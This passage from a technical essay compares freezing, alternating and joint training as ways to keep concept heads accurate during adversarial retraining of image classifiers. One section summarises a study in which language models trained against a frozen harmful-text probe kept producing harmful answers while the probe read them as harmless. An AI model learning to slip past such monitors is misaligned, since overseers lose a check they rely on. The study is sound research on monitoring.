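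The guarantee holds only while the input stays the same, and an attack changes the input. The shortest change that brings the retrained output back to the edge of "cardinal" moves this photograph from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.39, 0.49)$. The untouched head then scores 0.39 and predicts "no red wing", although the wing is as red as before. An attacker who targets the head directly needs a change of only 0.5 along the first coordinate, the same as before retraining.

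Freezing doesn't make the heads robust. Concept accuracy on attacked photographs can get worse, because attacks on the retrained output produce images unlike those that fooled the old one. A developer who cares about accuracy on attacked photographs has to measure it after each round of retraining. If the attacks are small, the existing concept labels still apply, because changing a few pixel values slightly doesn't change the colour of a wing.

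### Freezing first and releasing later

A developer can also freeze the trunk only until the upper layers have adapted, and then train everything. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known argument for this order. The researchers added a new linear output to pretrained image networks, then either trained only that output or fine-tuned all the weights. On ten datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like those in training, while training only the output averaged 83%. On test images from a different source, fine-tuning averaged 59% and training only the output averaged 66%.

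Their explanation is that a new output layer starts with random weights and makes large errors, and the gradients of those errors change the trunk before the output layer has improved. In a linear trunk, these gradients change only the directions that the training images span (this is the factor $x \cdot x'$ in the one-step formula). Images with no component in those directions keep their old features, but the output layer adapts to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they prove that stopping training early doesn't prevent it in a two-layer linear network.

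Their remedy was to fit the output on a frozen trunk first, then fine-tune everything. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on the shifted images and 1 point on the unshifted ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

A hundredth of the movement may well be harmless to a concept head, but the guarantee holds only while the trunk is frozen. The result also applies only partly to adversarial retraining, because a deployed classifier's output is already fitted and its errors come from attacks rather than from a random start. Kumar and colleagues tested shifts in the data but not attacks.

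In the worked example, unfreezing $W$ after step 16 changes nothing at first, because the loss on the training photograph is zero. But the frozen run has changed the overlap between head and output, $u \cdot v$, from 0.6 to −1. Suppose the next attacker finds a real cardinal that the output now misses. It is also at $(1, 0)$, apart from some detail the trunk ignores. If the developer trains $W$ on it, the head's score falls by 0.1 per step, compared with 0.06 in the original run. Freezing first can therefore leave a head more vulnerable to damage from later training of the trunk, at least when the output has learned to depend more heavily on that head's concept.

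### What a frozen trunk can't separate

That cardinal also shows the main weakness of freezing. If $h(x_1) = h(x_2)$, then $f(h(x_1)) = f(h(x_2))$ for every $f$. A summer tanager is a red bird much like a cardinal but without the crest. If the trunk discards the crest, the two birds may have the same activations, and then no upper layers can distinguish them, regardless of size or training time. A developer who could change the trunk might get it to encode the crest.

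Exact collisions are rare in large networks, but an attacker can create them. With $S$ as before for the attacker's allowed changes, let

$$T(x) = \{\, h(x + \delta) : \delta \in S \,\}$$

be all the activations the attacker can reach from photograph $x$. If $T(x_1)$ and $T(x_2)$ have a point in common and the two birds belong to different species, any $f$ must misclassify at least one of the attacked photographs. This doesn't depend on the size of $f$ or on how many attacked examples the developer collects.

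Near-collisions also make the output vulnerable to small attacks. Suppose the trunk does encode the crest, but its activations for a cardinal and a tanager differ by only 0.01. A linear output that scores them +1 and −1 needs a weight vector of length at least 200. Any attack that moves the activations by 0.01 in the right direction then reverses the answer.

Whether freezing works therefore depends on how far attacks can move the activations at the layer where the heads are attached.

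### How deep attacks reach

Several experiments suggest that ordinary adversarial attacks hardly disturb a network's intermediate layers. A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, tested a ResNet152 image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When an attack changed the final classification, the intermediate layers still mostly represented the original class. Attacks on one intermediate layer had little effect on classifications made from earlier or later layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) likewise report in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that after an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the intermediate features still look mostly like those of a dog.

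An older paper, *FDA* (2019), got a similar result by reconstructing images from deep features. Reconstructions from attacked images closely resembled those from clean ones when the attack targeted the output. But when the attack targeted the features, the later layers lost much of the original image's information.

In the CLIP image encoder, a vision model trained on captioned images, the effect of an attack on concept probes depends more on depth. When an attack turned a lemon into a "tomato", the "sphere" probe on layer 11, the last layer, gradually switched on, and the "ovaloid" probe on that layer switched off. The output of the "sphere" probes on layers 0 and 6 didn't change. In an attack from lemon to banana, the output of the "yellow" probe stayed the same at every layer tested, as one might expect, since both fruits are yellow. These results are preliminary and come from a few images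 of fruit, but they suggest that a head near the end of the trunk is more exposed than one in the middle.

If this were the only consideration, freezing would be close to ideal, because the trunk would still encode the dog and the developer would only have to train the upper layers to stop classifying it as a car.

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether adversarially retraining only the later layers makes a network robust. They divided VGG and ResNet networks trained on ordinary images into six modules, froze the modules before some cut-off, and reinitialised and adversarially retrained the rest. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the late modules did not make the networks robust, while retraining only the early ones gave most of the benefit. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the middle modules mattered as well, but retraining without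 the first two still gave poor robustness.

They also compared the activations of clean and attacked images. The two distributions already differed substantially after the first block of a ResNet-50, and they hardly overlapped after the fourth. So attacks change the activations in early layers, even if a probe there would still classify the attacked images correctly.

The two groups of results are easier to reconcile if one asks which output the attack was aimed at. The experiments that found intact middle layers used attacks on the existing output. An attacker who can fool the last few layers has no need to disturb the rest. Once the developer has hardened those layers, the next attack has to find another way to change the answer, and the frozen layers offer one. Siddiqui and Breuel computed their attacks against the retrained networks, which is the relevant test here. (This reading is an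 inference, since none of these experiments followed the same network through both stages.)

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) tested such an attack on seven published defences whose developers had reported high robustness against PGD. The attack fits a small classifier to an intermediate layer and alters the image to make that classifier fail. Attacks on fairly early layers often carried through to the final output and sharply reduced accuracy. In an ordinarily trained network, attacking the 17th convolutional layer disrupted features across the whole model.

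This last result seems to contradict the workshop paper, which found that attacks on one layer had little effect on others. The two studies used different networks, and one compared channel activations while the other compared class predictions. For a developer deciding whether to freeze the layers below the heads, Yu and colleagues' result matters more, because a defence has to withstand the worst attack available and they found attacks that worked.

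### How much the upper layers can correct

The most favourable evidence for freezing comes from language models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic built detectors for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They kept a large model fixed and retrained only a copy of its last layers, as a separate branch from the earlier layers. The original model didn't change, so any probe on it would have kept working.

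The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set included about 2,500 prompts that human attackers had written against other classifiers. A branch with one retrained layer performed nearly as well as a fully retrained copy of the model, and about as well as a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much compute to run as the large model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

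So a frozen trunk kept enough information for that task, and a single layer was enough to use it. But Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody had attacked these detectors directly, and warn that the results might look worse if somebody did. This is a serious gap given what happened when Siddiqui and Breuel attacked their retrained networks, although changing the wording of a prompt is a different kind of attack from changing pixels.

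Freezing also takes less compute when the training examples are fixed. If contractors have written a set of difficult sentences, the developer can compute $h$ once for each and train $f$ on the stored values. Stored values aren't enough for PGD, because each new attack requires passing gradients back through the trunk to the pixels.

For image classifiers under pixel attacks, the result of freezing the trunk depends heavily on how the developer first trained it. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) froze everything below the final layer and trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10 on unattacked images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels for trunks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and by up to 5 for trunks trained on ImageNet.

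| Frozen trunk | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 88.33% | 22.66% |

The output had no robustness with an ordinary trunk and some with a robust trunk, but much less than full adversarial training can give. A network of the same type as in the last row reached 53.11% when all its layers were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

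Shafahi and colleagues trained the final layer only on ordinary images, so the zeros don't show what adversarial training of that layer could have achieved. They also tried adding more layers on top of the ordinary ImageNet trunk, this time for CIFAR-100. With five hidden layers, accuracy under PGD rose to 6.61%, but it fell back to 0.00% under a different attack. The extra layers probably made the gradients harder for PGD to follow without making the classifier more robust.

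*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) tested an earlier claim that retraining the final layer of a robust network on ordinary images preserves its robustness. Across several models, clean accuracy rose, but robustness fell by more. So the upper layers need to be trained on attacked examples even when the trunk is robust.

Training only the output layer on attacked examples, with the layers below it frozen, can work well. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) compared six ways of adversarially fine-tuning a robust pretrained model. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, training only a linear output gave the highest robustness of the six, with similar accuracy on clean images. It did less well on average across all the datasets.

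Claims that a frozen ordinary trunk makes a classifier robust deserve some suspicion. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) discusses a classifier that Yagoda and colleagues built on an image generator's frozen features, with a reported accuracy of 46.0% under attack. The classifier adds fresh random noise each time it runs, and an attack that averages over the noise could reduce that accuracy to 17.3%. With the noise fixed, a linear output on similar features still needed robust training to be competitive.

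### A frozen trunk with concept probes

The experiment closest to a classifier with concept heads is not adversarial. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted to let a doctor correct the concepts of an ordinary classifier, which side heads don't normally allow. Their method fits a probe $q$ to the activations $h$ and then looks for new activations $h'$ that agree with the doctor's concept values $c'$ but stay close to the old ones:

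$$h' = \arg\min_{\tilde h} \; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde h), c'\big) + d(h, \tilde h).$$

Here $d$ measures distance, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the doctor's values count. The upper layers then compute the output from $h'$.

On chest X-rays this did little at first, presumably because the upper layers made little use of the concepts. Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned the upper layers on edited activations, with the trunk and the probe fixed. Afterwards the corrections did improve the diagnosis. They chose to fix the trunk partly because a moving trunk would have required refitting the probe inside the training loop. For comparison, they also fine-tuned whole networks on the task and the concepts together. The table gives the average AUC of the concept predictions:

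| Dataset | Before | Upper layers only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.784 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.748 |

The middle columns match almost exactly, as the guarantee requires (the difference of 0.001 probably comes from fitting a probe separately). The output's AUC rose from 0.789 to 0.808 on the X-rays and fell only slightly, from 0.879 to 0.873, on CIFAR-10. But freezing leaves mediocre heads mediocre, while training the trunk on concept labels can improve them, as the last column shows. Laguna and colleagues used a small labelled set to fit the probe and edit the activations, so their method as a whole needs concept labels, even though protecting the heads doesn't.

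### Penalising movement instead of forbidding it

If the frozen trunk turns out to be the obstacle, the developer can let it move a little. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with a penalty on the distance between new and old activations, weighted by $\lambda_d$:

$$\min_{f,h} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(h(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda_d \,\lVert h(x_i) - h^{\text{old}}(x_i) \rVert \Big].$$

They trained only the final layer for the first half of the run, then trained all the weights except the batch-normalisation parameters. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a penalty of $\lambda_d = 0.005$, they reached 79.35% accuracy on clean images and 17.61% under PGD. The fully frozen trunk had reached 72.05% and 17.70%, so letting the weights move slightly raised clean accuracy by 7 points with almost no loss of robustness. Weakening the penalty to 0.001 raised clean accuracy to 86.15% but reduced accuracy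 under attack to 4.70%.

They measured no concepts, but the penalty would also limit damage to a linear head. Its score can change by at most

$$\lvert u \cdot h^{\text{new}}(x) - u \cdot h^{\text{old}}(x) \rvert \le \lVert u \rVert \,\lVert h^{\text{new}}(x) - h^{\text{old}}(x) \rVert,$$

and the penalty keeps the right-hand side small without using any concept labels.

For adversarial retraining, it would probably be better to pull the new activations of an attacked photograph towards the old activations of the clean original. The heads would then get nearly their usual input even under attack, which full freezing can't provide. Either version of the penalty applies only to photographs in the training set, so the developer has to measure how far the activations have moved on any others.

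## The case for alternating between output and concept updates

A frozen trunk protects the heads, but it may also keep the classifier from becoming robust. Siddiqui and Breuel got little robustness from retraining only the later layers of image networks, and those layers can't use a cardinal's crest to distinguish it from a tanager if the trunk discards information about the crest. A developer can instead let adversarial retraining change the trunk and repair the heads at intervals. The heads only have to be accurate when somebody consults them, so temporary failures during training don't matter much.

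### The algorithm

The developer needs one set of photographs with species labels to attack, and another with concept labels. The sets don't have to overlap. Each round has four steps.

1. In the task phase, attack the current network and train the trunk and upper layers on the attacked photographs for a chosen number of steps:

$$\min_{h,f} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in S} L_Y\big(f(h(x_i+\delta)), y_i\big).$$

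2. Measure concept accuracy on held-out photographs.
3. In the concept phase, use the concept labels in one of two ways. The first version refits the heads and leaves the trunk alone. The second keeps the upper layers fixed and trains the trunk together with the heads:

$$\min_{c} \sum_{i,k} L_C\big(c_k(h(x_i)), a_{ik}\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{h,c} \sum_{i,k} L_C\big(c_k(h(x_i)), a_{ik}\big).$$

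4. Attack the network again and measure the task output. Stop if the output and the heads are both good enough, and otherwise return to step 1.

Refitting the heads can't make the output less robust or affect the next task phase, because the output $f(h)$ doesn't depend on the heads. A developer who refits after each of ten task phases ends up with the same trunk as one who refits once, after the tenth. Fitting a linear head is a convex problem, so the final heads will be practically the same too. The earlier refits are useful only if somebody relies on the heads between rounds, for instance because the classifier is still in use. A single refit at the end is therefore the form of alternation that takes the least work, and Duan's median recovery of 0.981 after ordinary fine-tuning suggests it would often be enough.

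But a refitted head can be more fragile than the original. In the worked example, the original head still worked after eight training steps on red-winged birds. The refitted head has weights of $(25, 0)$ to make up for a red-wing signal of only 0.04. If the developer responds to a later attack with one more of these steps, the first coordinate falls from 0.04 to −0.02 and the refitted head's score falls from 1 to −0.5.

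Refitting the heads also fails if the concept's signal in the trunk's features is too weak to distinguish from noise. Training the trunk on concept labels can help even then, because the red wing is still in the photograph and the trunk can learn to encode it again. But this training may undo the robustness gained in the task phase. And if the heads are fixed, the trunk may learn features that make their predictions correct without encoding the concept.

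### The worked example with concept phases

This example uses the same photograph $x = (1, 0)$ of a red-winged bird that isn't a cardinal, and keeps the output weights $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the head $u = (1, 0)$ fixed. As before, each step of the task phase moves $h$ by $(-0.06, -0.08)$ until the output score is −1 or lower. The concept phase then trains $W$ on the label "red wing" with the loss $\max(0, 1 - u \cdot h)$. The gradient of this loss moves $h$ only along $u$, and training continues until the head's score is back at 1.

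| Round | Task steps | $h$ after task phase | Head score | $h$ after concept phase | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | (1, −1.28) | −0.42 |
| 2 | 6 | (0.64, −1.76) | 0.64 | (1, −1.76) | −0.81 |
| 3 | 2 | (0.88, −1.92) | 0.88 | (1, −1.92) | −0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | (0.94, −2.00) | 0.94 | (1, −2.00) | −1.00 |

Each head score is measured at the end of a task phase, and each output score at the end of the concept phase that follows. After round 4, both losses are zero and nothing changes.

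The process settles because the task phases lower both coordinates, while the concept phase restores only the first, so only the change in the second lasts. By the end, the trunk computes $h = (a,\; b - 2a)$. The head has its full signal back, and the whole correction to the output is in the coordinate that the head doesn't use. The output score for any photograph is $-a + 0.8b$, the same as in the runs with a frozen trunk and with unrepaired training.

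A developer who stops after round 1 has made a single repair at the end, the limiting case of the second version. The head works again and the output is still right about this photograph, but the smallest attack that flips the output has shrunk from 0.78 to 0.47, so the concept phase has undone a good part of the retraining. It would be better to stop after the task phase of round 2, when the output has its full margin and the head's score of 0.64 is still above the threshold. Until the process settles, whether the output or the head is in better condition depends on which phase came last.

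Freezing the trunk gave an equally good result here with less work, since the original trunk already encoded everything the output needed. Alternation is worth the trouble when it didn't. Suppose the photograph has a third input coordinate $e$, which is 1 if the bird has a crest, and the trunk ignores it at first. A cardinal and a tanager then both give $h = (1, 0)$. If the trunk is free to change, it can learn

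$$h = (a,\; b - 2a + 2.5e).$$

The cardinal is now at $(1, 0.5)$ with an output score of 1, the tanager is at $(1, -2)$ with a score of −1, and the head gives 1 for both.

### How long a task phase should last

With a limit of four steps per task phase, the head's score falls only to 0.76 before the next concept phase restores it. The process then takes seven rounds instead of four, but still 25 task steps in total, because each task step lowers the second coordinate by 0.08 and that coordinate has to reach −2. Any limit of eight or fewer keeps the head's score above its threshold of 0.5 throughout. With a limit of one, the score never falls below 0.94, and the procedure is close to training on both losses at once.

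Shorter phases therefore require no extra task steps here, and they make the first fall smaller. In a large network, they would mean more frequent switching and more passes over the concept labels. Shorter phases matter most if the heads have to stay usable during retraining. If nobody uses the heads until the end, a large fall in the first round does no harm, as long as the later rounds repair it.

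### When alternation settles

The process settles faster when the head and the output overlap less. If both have weights of length 1, each round multiplies the remaining error by $(u \cdot v)^2$, apart from rounding to whole steps. In the example this is 0.36, so five rounds reduce the error to less than a hundredth of its initial value. With an overlap of 0.95, the same reduction would take about 45 rounds. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) proves a bound of the same form for a linear model that alternates between two regression tasks, where the distance to the joint solution shrinks with the squared cosine of an angle between the tasks.

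Alternation never settles if no trunk can satisfy both requirements. Suppose the output weights are $v = (1, 0)$, the same as the head's, and the developer holds both fixed. The task phase requires the first coordinate to be −1 or lower, and the concept phase requires it to be at least 1. The task phase moves it from 1 to −1 in 20 steps, which makes the head wrong. The concept phase then moves it back, which makes the output wrong, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

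Shorter phases can hide this conflict but don't resolve it. With a limit of four task steps, the first coordinate moves between 1 and 0.6, so the head looks healthy throughout, but the output never becomes correct. A developer can detect this by checking whether the task loss at the start of each task phase keeps falling, as it should. Training the upper layers as well often resolves the conflict. In this example, $v = (-1, 0)$ would satisfy both requirements with the original trunk.

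*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko et al., 2023) gives a more general theory for linear classifiers that learn one task after another, with a weak penalty for moving away from their previous weights. It shows that learning a task then amounts to moving to the nearest weights that fit it with a margin of 1. If some weights fit all the tasks and the tasks recur in a cycle, the classifier converges to weights that fit them all, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per cycle. The worked example has the same form, because with $u$ and $v$ fixed, each requirement is a linear inequality in the entries of $W$.

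The condition that tasks recur matters because each round of adversarial retraining brings new attacks. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of new tasks on which the classifier keeps forgetting the old ones, however many it learns, even though one set of weights would fit them all. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old attacked examples in every later task phase, as Ziegler and colleagues did by training each new injury classifier on all the data collected so far. The theory also assumes that training on each task runs to completion. Stopping early can lead to different weights, so the theory gives only loose support for short phases. None of it carries over directly to a deep trunk, where the sets of suitable weights needn't be convex.

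### Alternation in a real image classifier

Nobody seems to have tested alternating between adversarially retraining an output and repairing side heads. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) used an alternating algorithm in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, but without adversarial attacks. They replaced one normalisation layer of an image network with a layer that first whitens the activations, which means centring them, removing the correlations between coordinates and giving every direction the same variance. The layer then rotates the result with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ so that each concept has its own axis.

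Training holds $Q$ fixed while it updates the rest of the network on the task. After every 20 batches, it updates $Q$ on concept examples with everything else fixed, turning each axis towards the average activation for its concept. This resembles the refitting version, except that the activations pass through $Q$ on their way to the output. Each rotation therefore changes the input of the upper layers, and the next task updates have to adapt the network to that change.

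Chen and colleagues started from networks already trained to classify scenes and trained them for one more pass over the data. The concepts came from a separate collection of labelled objects, so the scene photographs needed no concept labels.

| Network | Scene accuracy before | Scene accuracy with concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
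| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Frequent concept updates thus barely reduced accuracy and didn't noticeably slow training. The concepts also became easier to tell apart. Chen and colleagues measured this by dividing the average similarity between examples of different concepts by the similarity within a concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network, 0.85 in one trained with an additional concept loss and 0.35 with whitening. We can't attribute this improvement to alternation, because whitening removes correlations by itself. Whitening would also amplify a signal that had shrunk to 0.04, along with any noise in that coordinate.

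### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The best evidence on how often to refit comes from language models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, compares three ways of handling a probe while the model changes. One set of experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. The researchers fitted a linear probe at one layer to detect harmful text, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers.

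They then fine-tuned each model for up to 50 steps. At each step, the model wrote answers to 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe scored every token. One loss term pushed all the scores towards "harmless", and a second kept the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original. The frozen probe did not change. The continuously updated probe trained for another 2,000 steps after every model update, starting from its current weights, and the retrained probe started from scratch each time. Both of these probes were trained on the original 1,500 labelled answers, run through the current model.

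The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 test prompts were afterwards, rated from 0 to 1 by another language model. It also gives the AUC of a new linear probe fitted to each final model at the best layer.

| Probe during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe's AUC, Mistral | New probe's AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
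| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, because the activations had shifted across the probe's boundary. Refitting the probe either way made the answers much less harmful, though many were garbled, especially Mistral's. Neither kind of refit was consistently better, so the benefit came from refitting itself. A new probe worked about as well on every final model as on the original, which suggests that even training against the frozen probe had moved the information it relied on without erasing it.

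The probe study was a harder test for a probe than adversarial retraining is, because it pushed every answer towards "harmless", whatever its content. In adversarial retraining, the loss has no term for the concept heads, so any damage to them is a side effect. The concept phase that trains the trunk does send a signal through the heads, but it pushes each prediction towards the human label. Refitting kept up even in the probe study, which is encouraging, although species classifiers may have smaller and less redundant trunks than language models.

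A follow-up test gives some reason to repeat the concept phase. The researchers took a Llama model they had trained against 16 continuously updated probes and fine-tuned it, without probes, on 400 harmless conversations. Its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the same fine-tuning raised the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct's harmfulness only from 0.11 to 0.12. So what a network learns through probes may be lost in the next phase of ordinary training. The test measured the model's answers, not the accuracy of any probe, but a developer should still measure the heads after the last task phase, even if they did well after the last concept phase.

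### The same updates with the sign reversed

Another line of research alternates almost the same updates in order to destroy a concept. In adversarial concept removal, a developer wants the trunk not to encode, say, the gender of a writer. As Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, write it out, training alternates between

$$\min_{c} L_C\big(c(h), a\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{h,f} \Big[ L_Y\big(f(h), y\big) - L_C\big(c(h), a\big) \Big].$$

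The first update refits the head on the current trunk. The second trains the trunk and the upper layers on the task loss minus the concept loss, so it also pushes up the head's error.

Training with a reversed loss is difficult. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied the method to tweet classifiers. When they gave the reversed loss a weight above 5, training on the main task became so unstable that accuracy did not rise above 50%, which is chance. Restarting the head every few epochs did not help. Klochkov and colleagues also mention vanishing and unstable gradients as known problems, and replace the reversed loss with a penalty on the length of the refitted head's weights.

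These problems probably don't occur when alternation is used to preserve concepts. In concept removal, the head and the trunk have opposite training objectives, so each update can undo the one before, as in the example that cycles forever. In a concept phase, both are trained to lower the same loss. The only possible conflict is between the concepts and the task output, and that depends on whether one trunk can support accurate predictions of both.

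The removal results also show that a concept is hard to erase, even on purpose. Elazar and Goldberg found that, after 50 epochs, the head they had trained against predicted the writer's race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. A new classifier of the same design, fitted to the finished trunk, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither training stage had used. Without removal, a new classifier had reached 64.5%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern, in that a separate probe still recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information. So a head at chance level doesn't prove that the concept is gone, but "not erased" is a weak claim here, because an accuracy of 56% would be useless to an overseer.

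A developer therefore can't choose between the two versions of the concept phase by looking at the old heads. Refitting the heads should come first, since it takes little compute and can't harm the output. If the refitted heads still do poorly on held-out photographs, the developer has a reason to train the trunk on concept labels and accept the risk to robustness.

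## The case for training output and concepts together

Alternating updates repair the heads only after they fail. A developer can instead add the concept loss to the adversarial retraining objective, so that every training step uses the concept labels. Making a head worse then raises the objective, so training should keep the trunk's weights at values where the heads work. If it does, the heads stay usable throughout and need no repair phase.

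### The joint objective

With side heads, the objective is

$$\min_{h,f,c} \; \sum_i \max_{\delta \in S} L_Y\big(f(h(x_i+\delta)), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j,k} L_C\big(c_k(h(x_j)), a_{jk}\big).$$

The first sum covers the photographs with species labels and the second covers those with concept labels, and the two sets can differ. This is Koh and colleagues' joint schedule adapted to side heads, with the species loss computed on attacked photographs.

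The concept loss here uses clean photographs, so it protects concept accuracy only on those. A developer who wants the heads to work under attack can compute the concept loss on $x_i+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change found by the attack on the output. This requires no extra attack, but the attacked photographs need concept labels. This method trains the heads on images that fool the output, where an overseer most wants to compare the heads with the output.

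An attacker who knows about the heads may aim at them directly. To prepare for that, the developer has to run a second attack at each step:

$$\lambda \sum_j \max_{\delta \in S} \sum_k L_C\big(c_k(h(x_j+\delta)), a_{jk}\big).$$

This roughly doubles the cost of generating attacks.

### The worked example with both losses

Take the red-winged bird at $x = (1, 0)$ again, with the output weights $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the head $u = (1, 0)$ fixed. The task loss is still $\max(0, 1+s)$, and the concept loss is now $\lambda(1 - u \cdot h)^2$. Each step of size 0.1 moves the first coordinate down by 0.06 while the task loss is active, and up by $0.2\lambda(1 - u \cdot h)$. These balance when

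$$u \cdot h = 1 - \frac{0.3}{\lambda}.$$

So the head's score falls towards this value and stays there while the task loss is active. When $\lambda$ is at least 0.6, the score never reaches the threshold of 0.5. The table shows a run with $\lambda = 1$.

| Steps | $h$ | Output score | Head score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 8 | (0.75, −0.64) | −0.06 | 0.75 |
| 23 | (0.70, −1.84) | −1.05 | 0.70 |
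| 31 | (0.87, −2.00) | −1.08 | 0.87 |
| 50 | (1.00, −2.00) | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The output is correct from step 8 on, one step later than without the concept loss. After step 23 the task loss is zero on most steps, so the concept loss can pull the head's score back to 1. This sometimes raises the output score above −1 and reactivates the task loss for a step. Joint training ends at $h = (1, -2)$, as alternation does, and both take 25 steps with an active task loss.

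With a smaller $\lambda$, training reaches the same end point, but the head fails temporarily on the way. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the head's score falls below 0.5 at step 12 and is 0.31 when the task loss first reaches zero. This failure would matter more in adversarial retraining than it does here, because new attacks keep raising the task loss above zero. If $\lambda$ is above 10, each concept step overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and training diverges unless the developer takes smaller steps.

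If $u$ has length 1 and the training photograph is the same, the score for other heads and outputs settles at $1 - (u \cdot v)(dL/ds)/(2\lambda)$. A head that overlaps strongly with the output therefore needs a larger $\lambda$, so a single $\lambda$ for 112 heads will protect some better than others.

### A conflict that no weight resolves

Training succeeds in this example because the correction can go into the trunk's second coordinate. Suppose instead that the trunk has only one unit, so $h$ is a single number. The head reads $h$ directly, and the output is $s = 0.6h$, with the weight fixed. Then $h$ must be above 0.5 for the head to predict "red wing", but below 0 for the output to be right and below −1.67 for it to have its full margin.

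Alternation would cycle forever here, but joint training settles on a compromise. For $\lambda$ above about 0.11, the minimum is again at $h = 1 - 0.3/\lambda$, which gives:

| Weight of the concept loss | Output | Head |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below 0.3 | right | wrong |
| $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.6 | wrong | wrong |
| $\lambda$ above 0.6 | wrong | right |

So a compromise can be worse than dropping either requirement. The run also looks normal, because the total loss falls and then levels off. The developer should therefore watch the two losses separately and suspect a conflict if both level off above zero. Adding units to the trunk or training the output weight would resolve the conflict, as with alternation.

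### Errors under the three schedules

Real classifiers have far more than one unit, so the conflict may be rare. The 2020 comparison by Koh and colleagues covers bottlenecks trained without attacks. Besides the birds, it includes 36,369 knee X-rays, on which the network grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The X-ray columns give root mean square errors.

| Schedule | Species error | Bird concept error | Arthritis grade error | X-ray concept error |
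|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |

On the birds, joint training had the lowest error on both the concepts and the species. On the X-rays, the two tied on the grade, and joint training was slightly worse on the concepts. Neither dataset shows much conflict between predicting the output well and predicting the concepts well.

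The bird result is less impressive than it looks. The original attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the majority label for each attribute. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. The species therefore determines all 112 attributes, and the two losses can hardly conflict. The X-ray data are a better test because the concepts can differ between patients with the same grade.

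Their network with the concepts as a side task is the closest to a classifier with side heads. It had the lowest species error of all the networks, 16.2%, so the concept loss seems to have helped the output. But they don't report its concept error, which would have been the most useful number for a developer deciding how to protect side heads.

In another test, Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background during training and swapped the backgrounds afterwards. The joint bottleneck's species error was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for an ordinary network, and its concept error rose to 6.9%. So concept labels can make a network depend less on accidental cues. This test didn't involve attacks, and the next section discusses whether labels such as those for an object's parts also help against them.

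### Joint training under attacks on the concepts

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models against attackers who change the concept predictions without changing the species prediction. They compared joint and sequential training with a two-stage hybrid, which trains only the concept predictor in the first half, then the whole model on both losses at a lower learning rate in the second.

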